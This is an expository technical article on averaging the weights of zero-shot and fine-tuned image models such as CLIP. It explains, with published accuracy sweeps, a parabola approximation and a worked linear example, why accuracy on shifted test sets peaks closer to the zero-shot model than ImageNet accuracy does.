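# Why accuracy on shifted data peaks closer to the zero-shot model than in-distribution accuracy does

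## Averaging a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model

Weight averaging combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Here, one version is a large pretrained model, and the other is the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a single dataset. A mixing coefficient α sets the fine-tuned model's share of the average. Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and values in between give new models that nobody trained directly.

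Researchers test these mixtures on two kinds of data. In-distribution accuracy is measured on data of the same kind as the fine-tuning data. Shifted accuracy, also called out-of-distribution accuracy, is measured on data for the same task that differ systematically from the fine-tuning data, such as sketches when the model was fine-tuned on photographs. As the fine-tuned model's weight α grows, both accuracies usually rise and then fall, but shifted accuracy usually peaks at a smaller α, closer to the zero-shot model.

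### Classifying from class names

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs and raises the similarity between the vectors of the N real pairs while lowering it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

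That is enough to build a classifier without labelled examples. The model encodes a caption for each class, using a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. If g(x) is the vector for image x and the columns of a matrix W are the caption vectors, the scores are g(x)ᵀW. These scores, before any conversion to probabilities, are the logits. W is the last linear layer of an ordinary classifier, except that it came from text.

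The wording of the captions affects accuracy somewhat. For example, ImageNet, the standard image classification dataset, has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, so the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. Using the template instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's labels. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. A pretrained model used in this way, without training on the task's own data, is called a zero-shot model.

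### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and adjusts them to reduce the model's errors on a labelled training set. It can change only the last layer W, or it can change the image encoder as well, which is called "end-to-end" fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning raises in-distribution accuracy because it optimises for images from that distribution. But some regularities hold only in one dataset, and the training loss rewards those just as much as the ones that hold everywhere. Radford and colleagues argued that a zero-shot model should be unable to exploit patterns peculiar to a dataset it never trained on, but cautioned that it can still exploit any misleading pattern that its pretraining data share with the test set.

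"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports that fitting a new last layer to CLIP on ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy over seven shifted test sets. The paper asks whether the gain came mainly from "exploiting spurious correlations" and says it has no confident answer.

### ImageNet and its five shifted test sets

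ImageNet sorts images into 1,000 classes, and its usual test set (officially the validation set) holds 50,000 of them. The instructions to its annotators asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) recounts, which is what makes drawings such a natural test of shift. Five other test sets recur in this literature:

- **ImageNetV2.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure, with Flickr photos from a similar period and paid crowd workers as annotators, to get 10,000 new images.
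- **ImageNet-R.** Its makers searched Flickr for words like "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo" and had crowd workers filter the results, which left 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- **ImageNet Sketch.** This set replaces the photographs with hand-drawn sketches, 50,000 of them across all 1,000 classes by the count in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).
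- **ObjectNet.** Its makers assembled images of objects in varied scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- **ImageNet-A.** Its makers kept natural images that a ResNet-50 had got wrong, 7,500 of them in 200 classes.

ImageNetV2 is the odd one out, being as close to a copy of ImageNet as its makers could manage. (Even so, the models they tested scored 11 to 14 points lower on it.)

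The accuracies below are percentages for the best CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px. They come from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). Most of what follows builds on that paper.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer tuned | Tuned end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
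| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Only the comparisons along a row mean much. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, so a score of 89.0% on ImageNet-R and 76.6% on ImageNet doesn't mean that cartoons are easier for the model to classify than photographs.

Fine-tuning helps on the near-copy and hurts on the other four. The heavy form scores one point higher on ImageNet than the light form, but four points lower in average shifted accuracy. The damage also depends on training details that barely affect in-distribution accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues changed the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of ten with a smaller CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.3 points and shifted accuracy by as much as 8.

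### The weight average

Their remedy, WiSE-FT (short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), is very simple. Fine-tune as usual, then average the weights from before and after, entry by entry. With θ0 for the zero-shot weights and θ1 for the fine-tuned weights, the mixture has weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1.

The averaged model is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the two models. At α = 0.5, with end-to-end tuning, it scored 86.8% on ImageNet and averaged 76.9% over the five shifted sets. It outperformed the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing more is known about the data.

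An older way of combining two models is to run both and average their outputs, which makes an output-space ensemble. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the two methods coincide. The image encoder g is then the same at both ends, only W differs, and the mixture's logits are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)·W0 + α·W1] = (1 − α)·g(x)ᵀW0 + α·g(x)ᵀW1.

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' logits, so in this case we can analyse the weight average one image at a time. When the two models disagree, the weight average tends to predict the same class as the model with the larger margin. The equality applies to logits, and averaging the two models' probabilities could give a different answer.

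When fine-tuning also changes the encoder, the equality no longer holds, because the output of a deep network is not a linear function of its weights. There is then no general reason to expect the average of two good sets of weights to perform well.

### Why averaging normally fails, and why it works here

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks can fail, partly because a network's hidden units have no fixed order. For example, a network with two hidden units and the output a1·max(0, w1·x) + a2·max(0, w2·x) returns x for every input x when w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1). Swapping the two units gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and the network still returns x. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

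In real networks, this kind of mismatch can occur in far more ways. A layer with d units has d! equivalent orderings, and the counts multiply across layers (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*). Nothing makes two networks trained from separate random starts settle on the same ordering.

A shared starting point helps only if it is the right kind. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of one randomly initialised network on the same data, with different random data orders and image distortions. They measured the error of the weight averages along the line between the two trained networks. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two ends. If the barrier is about zero (they allowed up to 2%, for noise), the networks are linearly mode connected.

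For every network except a very small one, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies started from identical weights. The rise disappeared when the researchers partly trained the network before copying it. A ResNet-20 on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 needed 3% of the training run, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%.

A pretrained model is well past that stage. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from the same random weights. Fine-tuned models also stay close to the pretrained weights. On one set of photographs, two fine-tuned models were 193 apart in weight space, while two models trained from random weights were 815 apart. Crisostomi attributes part of the effect to pretraining,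 which has already fixed the arrangement of the units.

WiSE-FT goes slightly beyond this finding. Each of Neyshabur's pairs consisted of two fine-tuned models, whereas WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, which only makes sense if the starting model can already do the task. Models on the line between the two stay accurate, but this is an empirical observation. Wortsman and colleagues list two open problems: the exact shape of the error landscape and how error on the two kinds of data is connected.

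### Two ways to draw the results

We can plot accuracy against α, with one curve per test set. A curve's peak is the α at which accuracy on that test set is highest. The peak gap is the in-distribution peak minus the shifted peak, and it is positive for most of the shifted sets above.

Suppose that each curve climbs to a single peak and then descends, with the shifted peak at the smaller α. This splits the range of α into three stretches:

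- Below the shifted peak both curves are still climbing. Any α here is worse on both counts than the shifted peak itself.
- Above the in-distribution peak both curves are descending. Any α here is worse on both counts than the in-distribution peak.
- Between the peaks, in-distribution accuracy climbs while shifted accuracy descends. Moving α either way gains one and loses the other.

So the sensible choices of α lie in the interval between the two peaks, including the peaks themselves, and the peak gap is the length of that interval. If the gap were zero, a single α would be best for both kinds of data. An α outside the interval gives lower accuracy on both kinds of data than the nearer peak does, but it isn't necessarily worse than every α inside. For example, an α just below the shifted peak can easily give better shifted accuracy than the α at the in-distribution peak.

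The other plot leaves out α and shows each mixture as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. The points trace a path from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. Under the same single-peak assumption, the path rises to the right until shifted accuracy peaks, falls to the right until in-distribution accuracy peaks, and then falls to the left. The section between the two peaks is the trade-off interval. The plot shows how much each accuracy changes over this interval, but not how far apart the peaks are in α, because the spacing of the points depends on how fast the accuracies change.

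Plotting shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy is useful mainly because unrelated models can be included. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers fall close to a line, and a model's height above that line is its "effective robustness". For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line as 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2. Zero-shot CLIP has 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, so the line gives about 64.8% on ImageNetV2. It scores 70.5%, which is 5.7 points higher. For the end-to-end model, the line gives 75.5% and the actual score is 76.8%, only 1.3 points higher. This second estimate is rough because it extends the line past the best model used in the fit, which had 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 but removed most of the effective robustness. Effective robustness can therefore drop even when shifted accuracy doesn't, and only a drop in shifted accuracy affects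 the peaks.

### Concave, or merely above the line?

The single-peak assumption was doing real work there, and the published observation about these curves does not supply it. Wortsman and colleagues report that on ImageNet and all five shifted sets

accuracy at α ≥ (1 − α)·(accuracy at 0) + α·(accuracy at 1)

for every α. In other words, the curve never dips below the straight line between its own endpoints. That line is a modest standard, because anyone can reach it without averaging weights at all, by using the fine-tuned model on a random share α of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest. They also observe that some α matches or beats both endpoints on each of the six sets.

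Concavity is a stronger property. A curve is concave if it never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. A concave curve can have a flat top but not two separate peaks, which are possible if the curve only stays above the line between its endpoints. For example, invented accuracies of 70, 80, 76, 82 and 75 at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 stay above that line between the endpoints but peak at both 0.25 and 0.75. A curve can also have a single peak without being concave, as a bell-shaped curve does, because its tails are not concave.

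Accuracy is concave over evenly spaced values of α if each step adds no more accuracy than the step before. The ImageNet accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues give for the end-to-end model, at steps of 0.05, meet this condition throughout. Their ImageNetV2 accuracies don't, because they go from 79.3% to 79.2% and back to 79.3% between α = 0.55 and α = 0.65. That change is about ten images in a test set of 10,000.

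## Where the peaks lie in six image models

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models end-to-end on ImageNet. Their appendix reports the accuracy of the weight averages on ImageNet and all five shifted sets at 21 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so we can use it to measure the gap between the peaks.

Two of the six are CLIP models, ViT-L/14@336px and the smaller ViT-B/16. ALIGN, BASIC-M and BASIC-L were also trained on images paired with text, but from other collections. The last is a ViT-H/14, an ordinary image classifier trained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset with about 18,000 classes. It has no text encoder, so the researchers built its zero-shot classifier by hand. They matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to a JFT class and reused those classes' last-layer weights.

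The table shows the α at which each accuracy is highest. A range means that several values of α give the same accuracy to the one decimal place the paper reports. The last column is the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges.

| Model | ImageNet peak (α) | Accuracy there | Shifted peak (α) | Accuracy there | Peak gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.65–0.75 | 82.6 | 0.40 | 63.5 | 0.30 |
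| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.60–0.70 | 87.1 | 0.35 | 77.4 | 0.30 |
| ALIGN | 0.90–0.95 | 88.3 | 0.45–0.55 | 78.4 | 0.43 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 0.90–1.00 | 85.4 | 0.60–0.70 | 72.5 | 0.30 |
| BASIC-M | 0.75–1.00 | 86.2 | 0.45 | 77.4 | 0.43 |
| BASIC-L | 0.50–0.80 | 87.9 | 0.10–0.20 | 85.0 | 0.50 |

"Shifted" here means the average over the five shifted sets. In every model it peaks at a smaller α than ImageNet does. This survives the least favourable reading of the ties, which takes the earliest ImageNet peak and the latest shifted one. The gap is then still at least 0.20, or four steps of the grid. (The same paper's sweeps with only the last layer tuned show the same ordering.)

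The positions of the peaks vary a lot between models. The JFT model's shifted peak is at 0.60–0.70, which is where the large CLIP model has its ImageNet peak. So no single value of α suits shifted data for every model, though the order of the two peaks is the same in each. Differences in training recipes probably explain some of the variation. For BASIC, the researchers tuned the text encoder as well as the image encoder and used only half of ImageNet's training images.

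### One model, test set by test set

An average over five test sets can hide differences between them, so the table below shows ViT-B/16 again with one row per set. The endpoint difference, Δ, is the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the zero-shot model's.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Δ | Peak (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 | 0.65–0.75 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | +9.0 | 0.70 |
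| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | −1.9 | 0.40 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | −3.4 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | −12.0 | 0.20–0.30 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | −13.1 | 0.25–0.30 |

Accuracy peaks later on test sets where fine-tuning helps more. The rows are sorted by Δ, and the peaks follow almost the same order.

ImageNetV2 counts as a shifted set, but accuracy on it peaks in the same place as accuracy on ImageNet, probably because its images were collected by copying ImageNet's procedure. Most of what a model learns from ImageNet's training images should therefore carry over to ImageNetV2, including patterns that help only on photographs gathered and labelled that way, and not on sketches or cartoons.

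This resemblance depends on the model. With the large CLIP model, accuracy on ImageNetV2 peaks at 0.50, somewhat before ImageNet. With BASIC-L, it peaks at 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.50–0.80 for ImageNet. BASIC-L is also the only model whose ImageNetV2 accuracy fell after fine-tuning, from 80.5% to 79.8%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Evidently, accuracy on a near-copy of ImageNet doesn't peak late unless fine-tuning improves it.

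Including ImageNetV2 in the shifted average narrows the gap between the peaks. For ViT-B/16, averaging only the other four sets, which contain drawings and odd photographs, moves the shifted peak from 0.40 to about 0.30.

Six models and five shifted sets make 30 pairs to compare with ImageNet. In 26 of them, the shifted set's peak, including ties, lies entirely closer to the zero-shot model than ImageNet's. In the other four, all involving ImageNetV2, the ranges overlap. The 30 pairs aren't independent, though, because they share one fine-tuning dataset and the same few test sets.

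### What a wrong choice costs

At α = 0.40, where the ViT-B/16 mixture has its highest shifted average, ImageNet accuracy is 80.5%, 2.1 points below its best. At α = 0.70, the middle of the ImageNet peak, the shifted average is 60.6%, 2.9 points below its best. The compromise at α = 0.50 loses 0.9 points on ImageNet and 0.5 on the shifted average.

These losses are small compared with the loss from not mixing at all. Even at α = 0.70, average shifted accuracy is 6.8 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. But the loss again varies widely across datasets. At α = 0.70, accuracy on ImageNetV2 is no lower than its best, while accuracy on ImageNet-A is 7.2 points below its best.

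When several values of α tie for the highest ImageNet accuracy, the smallest of them is the sensible choice. BASIC-M scores 86.2% on ImageNet at every value from 0.75 to 1.00, but its average accuracy on shifted data falls from 76.1% to 73.2% over that range. Using the fully fine-tuned model (α = 1.00) instead of α = 0.75 therefore lowers shifted accuracy by 2.9 points without improving ImageNet accuracy.

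The usual default of α = 0.50 works well for the CLIP models. Wortsman and colleagues found that the best α beat this default by at most 0.4 points on the average of ImageNet and shifted accuracy. For BASIC-L, however, α = 0.50 gives an average accuracy of 83.4% on shifted data, below the zero-shot model's 84.1%.

### Are the curves concave?

To test a curve for concavity, we again check that each step in α adds no more accuracy than the step before.

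For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the changes in accuracy between successive values of α begin at 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4, shrink to zero around α = 0.70, and end at −0.4. They never increase, so the curve is concave on the grid. We can check the ImageNet and shifted-average curves of all six models in the same way. Four of these twelve curves pass, namely the ImageNet curves for both CLIP models and the shifted-average curves for CLIP ViT-L/14 and BASIC-L. The other eight each fail at least once, with 15 failures among the 228 comparisons of successive changes across all twelve curves.

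Rounding to one decimal can explain 12 of the 15 failures of concavity, which are by 0.1 points. The other three are by 0.2, slightly more than rounding can produce. For instance, BASIC-L on ImageNet goes 87.9, 87.8, 87.9 between α = 0.50 and 0.60, and no concave curve rounds to that. The real dip could still be only a few images out of 50,000, so the curves are concave for practical purposes. Only BASIC-L's ImageNet curve is so flat that its peak is better described as a plateau.

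### A parabola through three points

The formula below links Δ to the position of the peak more exactly. It is a simple calculation on the published accuracies and does not come from the paper.

Take the accuracies at α = 0, 0.5 and 1. Write A0 for the zero-shot accuracy, and g for the midpoint gain, which is the accuracy at α = 0.5 minus the mean of the two endpoints. Exactly one parabola passes through the three points:

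accuracy(α) = A0 + Δ·α + 4g·α(1 − α).

The first two terms are a straight line from the zero-shot accuracy to the fine-tuned accuracy. The last term is a symmetric hump of height g on top of the line. On its own the hump would peak at 0.5, and the slope of the line moves the peak towards whichever model is better. The slope of the whole curve is Δ + 4g(1 − 2α). If g is positive, setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

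α = 1/2 + Δ/(8g).

For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Δ is 13.0. Accuracy is 81.7% at α = 0.5 and the endpoints average 74.8%, so g is 6.9. The formula therefore predicts a peak at α = 0.5 + 13.0/55.2 = 0.74. On the shifted average, Δ is −4.3 and g is 7.05, so the predicted peak is at 0.42. In the full sweep, accuracy peaks at 0.65–0.75 on ImageNet and at 0.40 on the shifted average.

| Model | Test data | Δ | g | Formula | Sweep |
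|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 13.0 | 6.9 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.75 |
| | Shifted | −4.3 | 7.05 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 9.6 | 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.70 |
| | Shifted | −4.7 | 5.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| ALIGN | ImageNet | 11.8 | 4.0 | 0.87 | 0.90–0.95 |
| | Shifted | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 12.5 | 3.75 | 0.92 | 0.90–1.00 |
| | Shifted | 4.5 | 4.55 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.70 |
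| BASIC-M | ImageNet | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.83 | 0.75–1.00 |
| | Shifted | −1.3 | 3.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| BASIC-L | ImageNet | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.80 |
| | Shifted | −7.8 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.20 |

The estimates are more accurate than one would expect from only three points. Eight of the twelve fall inside the measured range, and the other four miss it by 0.05 or less.

The formula fits the rest of the curve less well. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the parabola is about a point too low at α = 0.25 and its peak accuracy is 0.6 points too high, because the real curve climbs faster at first and then flattens. The formula can also fail on individual test sets. For BASIC-L on ImageNet Sketch, it predicts a peak at −0.18, which is outside the range, while the measured peak is at 0.05–0.10. For the same model on ImageNetV2, it predicts 0.44, while the measured peak is at 0.20–0.30.

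Most of the gap comes from Δ. The two values of g are close for both CLIP models and for ALIGN, and not far apart for the JFT model, but the two values of Δ are far apart for all of these models. If we recompute each ImageNet peak using the g of the shifted average, so that only Δ differs, the formula's gap barely changes for the CLIP models (it stays at 0.31 for ViT-B/16 and falls from 0.32 to 0.30 for ViT-L/14). It rises from 0.35 to 0.40 for ALIGN and falls from 0.29 to 0.22 for the JFT model.

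The BASIC models are a partial exception, because g also matters for them. Their midpoint gain g on ImageNet is about half their gain on shifted data or less, and dividing by this smaller g moves the ImageNet peak further from the middle. If g were equal on both, the gap between the peaks would be 0.22 instead of 0.38 for BASIC-M and 0.38 instead of 0.48 for BASIC-L, so Δ still accounts for more than half of the gap in each model.

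The peaks can separate even when fine-tuning doesn't lower shifted accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the JFT model's average accuracy on shifted data by 4.5 points and ALIGN's by 0.4. It raised their ImageNet accuracy by far more, and this difference is enough to separate the peaks.

This algebra describes the curves but doesn't explain them, since a parabola would fit equally well whatever the cause. We would expect a larger Δ on ImageNet, because training on ImageNet images helps most on ImageNet images. But the algebra doesn't show what the fine-tuned model learned that fails on sketches, or why mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned models gives accuracy several points above the average of the two on both kinds of data.

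### How well do the sweeps locate the peaks?

The order of the peaks is much more certain than their exact positions. As α goes from 0.55 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNetV2 is 73.0, 72.9, 73.1, 73.2 and 73.1. A tenth of a point is only ten images, so a slightly different set of photographs could easily move the peak from 0.70 to 0.55. The step size also limits how precisely sharper peaks can be located. If a single-peaked curve has its highest measured accuracy at 0.40, its true peak can be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45.

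Each sweep also uses one fine-tuned model. A second run with different settings would produce different weights, so α = 0.5 would be a different mixture. The tables don't show how far the peaks would move.

The peaks are read off the test data, so the highest of the 21 measured accuracies is likely to be slightly too high through luck. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a system for finding fashion products from images and text, also picks α on the evaluation benchmarks and calls this "standard practice". It argues that choosing a single number between two fixed models leaves little room for overfitting. That seems fair for the accuracies, and there is no obvious reason why luck would move the peaks on shifted data towards the zero-shot model in particular.

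Finding the shifted peak takes labelled shifted data, which practitioners usually lack. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead chose α by accuracy on held-out in-distribution data, which aims for the ImageNet peak rather than the shifted one. With an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16, this still raised average accuracy on shifted data from 54.8% to 61.3%, and ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.5%.

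### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

All six sweeps start from a zero-shot model that is already good at ImageNet. Two datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests for distribution shift, are much harder for CLIP. The task in iWildCam is to identify the animal species in pictures from automatic cameras, and the shifted test set comes from different cameras. The task in FMoW is to identify what a satellite image shows, and the shift is in place and time.

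Wortsman and colleagues tested both, but their tables give only the scores at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 and the best score over all α, without the α that produced it. The scores for iWildCam are macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each species and then averages over species. The shifted score for FMoW is accuracy in the region of the world where accuracy is lowest.

| Test | Zero-shot | α = 0.5 | Fine-tuned | Best α | Parabola's maximum |
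|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, in-distribution | 15.1 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 59.7 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 15.5 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| FMoW, in-distribution | 28.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| FMoW, shifted | 23.8 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

The last column is again calculated from the published scores. The parabola fits badly here, overshooting the real maximum by 1.7 to 3.9 points. Its peak positions do have the usual order (0.71 and 0.67 for iWildCam, 0.75 and 0.69 for FMoW), but with errors this large I wouldn't rely on them.

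On FMoW, the in-distribution score at α = 0.5 is below the fine-tuned model's, so if the curve has a single peak, that peak must be above 0.5. The shifted peak could be on either side of 0.5, so the usual order, with the shifted peak closer to the zero-shot model, is likely but unproven. On iWildCam, the in-distribution score at 0.5 equals the best score. The shifted score at 0.5 is 0.3 points below its best, and the table doesn't show whether the best α is above or below 0.5. If it is above, iWildCam could reverse the usual order.

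Other work on iWildCam doesn't settle the question. Goyal and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/16, whose zero-shot F1 is only 8.7. They tried ten values of α, and choosing the one with the best in-distribution validation score left the fine-tuned model's results unchanged, at 48.1 in-distribution and 35.0 on shifted data. The in-distribution peak is therefore at or near α = 1, and the shifted peak can match it but can hardly come later. On FMoW, they saw no gain from averaging for any of the standard fine-tuning methods they compared. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) likewise reports that the methods it compared did better on iWildCam without averaging at 0.5. The same averaging improved all of them on DomainNet, where the zero-shot model is strong.

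The disagreement with Wortsman's iWildCam results may be due to the zero-shot model. Wortsman used the large CLIP model with captions written for the task, which still performed poorly, but better than the zero-shot model here.

### Looking for a reversal

In the formula, the order of the peaks depends on Δ/g. Even where fine-tuning helps less on shifted data, an unusually small midpoint gain g there would be enough to make the shifted peak come later. For example, with invented values of Δ = 10 and g = 5 in-distribution, and Δ = 5 and g = 2 on shifted data, the in-distribution peak is at 0.75 and the shifted peak is at 0.81.

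The six ImageNet sweeps contain no clear case of this. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a tie on Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images in which the model must tell tumour from normal tissue. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives these accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Training data | α | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
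| Full training set | 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Full training set | 1 | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| Small subsets (average) | 0.5 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Small subsets (average) | 1 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

There are two classes, so the zero-shot model is close to guessing. Both accuracies are highest at α = 1, so the gap between their peaks is zero on this three-value grid, though a finer grid might still show a peak at, say, 0.9. With the full training set, shifted accuracy at 0.5 is 2.3 points below the straight line between the endpoints, so this curve isn't concave and lacks even the weaker property that Wortsman and colleagues observed on ImageNet. With the small subsets, both midpoints are almost ten points below the line.

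This makes sense if the gap depends on both models being useful. Mixing in a zero-shot model that can't do the task helps little on either kind of data, so both peaks are at the fine-tuned model.

The gap can also nearly close for the opposite reason, because the fine-tuned model is already good on shifted data. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes fine-tuning on partly masked images to make the model more robust. Averaging the resulting model with the zero-shot model improved average shifted accuracy only when α was close to 1, and even then it lowered in-distribution accuracy somewhat. The shifted peak therefore still came at a slightly smaller α than the in-distribution peak.

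Even on ImageNet, accuracy doesn't always rise and fall smoothly. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) compares nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tracks their accuracy on ImageNet-A along the line from the zero-shot model. Some gained a lot of accuracy along the line, while others showed what the paper calls a "failure mode". In those cases, we can learn little from the peak's position about the trade-off between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.

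## A worked linear model with one stable feature and one dataset-specific cue

The parabola through three points only approximates the accuracy curve of a real network, but for a linear model judged by squared error the curve is exactly a parabola, and we can work out by hand what separates the peaks. The smallest useful case has two inputs: a stable feature, which predicts the label in both the fine-tuning data and the shifted data, and a dataset-specific cue, which predicts it only in the fine-tuning data.

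Suppose the task is to estimate the severity of a lung disease from an X-ray. The stable feature is the size of the shadow on the lung. The cue is a small metal marker in the corner of the image. At the hospital that supplied the fine-tuning data, staff put the marker on the left for patients with laboured breathing and on the right for everyone else, so it predicts severity even among patients with equally large shadows. At a second hospital, staff pick the corner at random. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

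The model multiplies the shadow's size by one weight and the marker's position (+1 for left, −1 for right) by another, then adds the products. We measure shadow size in standard deviations from its average and assume it is unrelated to the marker's position.

| | Weight on shadow | Weight on marker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model, θ0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model, θ1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Best weights, first hospital | 1.0 | 0.4 |
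| Best weights, second hospital | 1.0 | 0 |

The zero-shot model puts too little weight on the shadow and none on the marker. Fine-tuning raises both weights to 0.1 above the values that work best at the first hospital.

### The best α as a projection

Write x for the vector of inputs, so that the model's estimate is θᵀx, and θ* for the weights with the lowest mean squared error on some distribution. Any other weights have a higher mean squared error. The excess, which we can call the loss, is

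loss(θ) = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. An error in an input's weight increases the loss more when that input varies more. In the example both inputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so Σ is the identity matrix I, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and θ*.

Now let v = θ1 − θ0 and follow the path θ0 + αv from the zero-shot to the fine-tuned model. Multiplying out gives

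loss(α) = loss(0) − 2α·vᵀΣ(θ* − θ0) + α²·vᵀΣv.

The coefficient of α², vᵀΣv, is the mean squared difference between the two models' estimates, so it is positive unless the models always agree. The loss is therefore a parabola that opens upwards, and the negative loss is concave along the path wherever θ* lies. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

α* = vᵀΣ(θ* − θ0) / (vᵀΣv).

Geometrically, this is a projection. When Σ = I, we drop a perpendicular from θ* onto the line through θ0 and θ1, and α* is the position where it lands. With a different Σ, we stretch some directions first. If α* falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best mixture is the nearer endpoint.

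In this linear example, with negative loss in place of accuracy, the midpoint gain is g = vᵀΣv/4, which depends on how much the two models disagree but not on θ*. Two distributions with the same Σ therefore have the same g, so the gap between their peaks comes entirely from the endpoint difference Δ. The sweeps of the two CLIP models showed roughly this pattern.

### Two hospitals, two peaks

In the example, v = (0.6, 0.5), so vᵀv = 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. For the first hospital, θ* − θ0 = (0.5, 0.4), and the in-distribution peak is at (0.30 + 0.20)/0.61 = 0.82. For the second, θ* − θ0 = (0.5, 0), and the shifted peak is at 0.30/0.61 = 0.49. The two peaks are 0.33 apart.

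| α | Weight on shadow | Weight on marker | In-distribution loss | Shifted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

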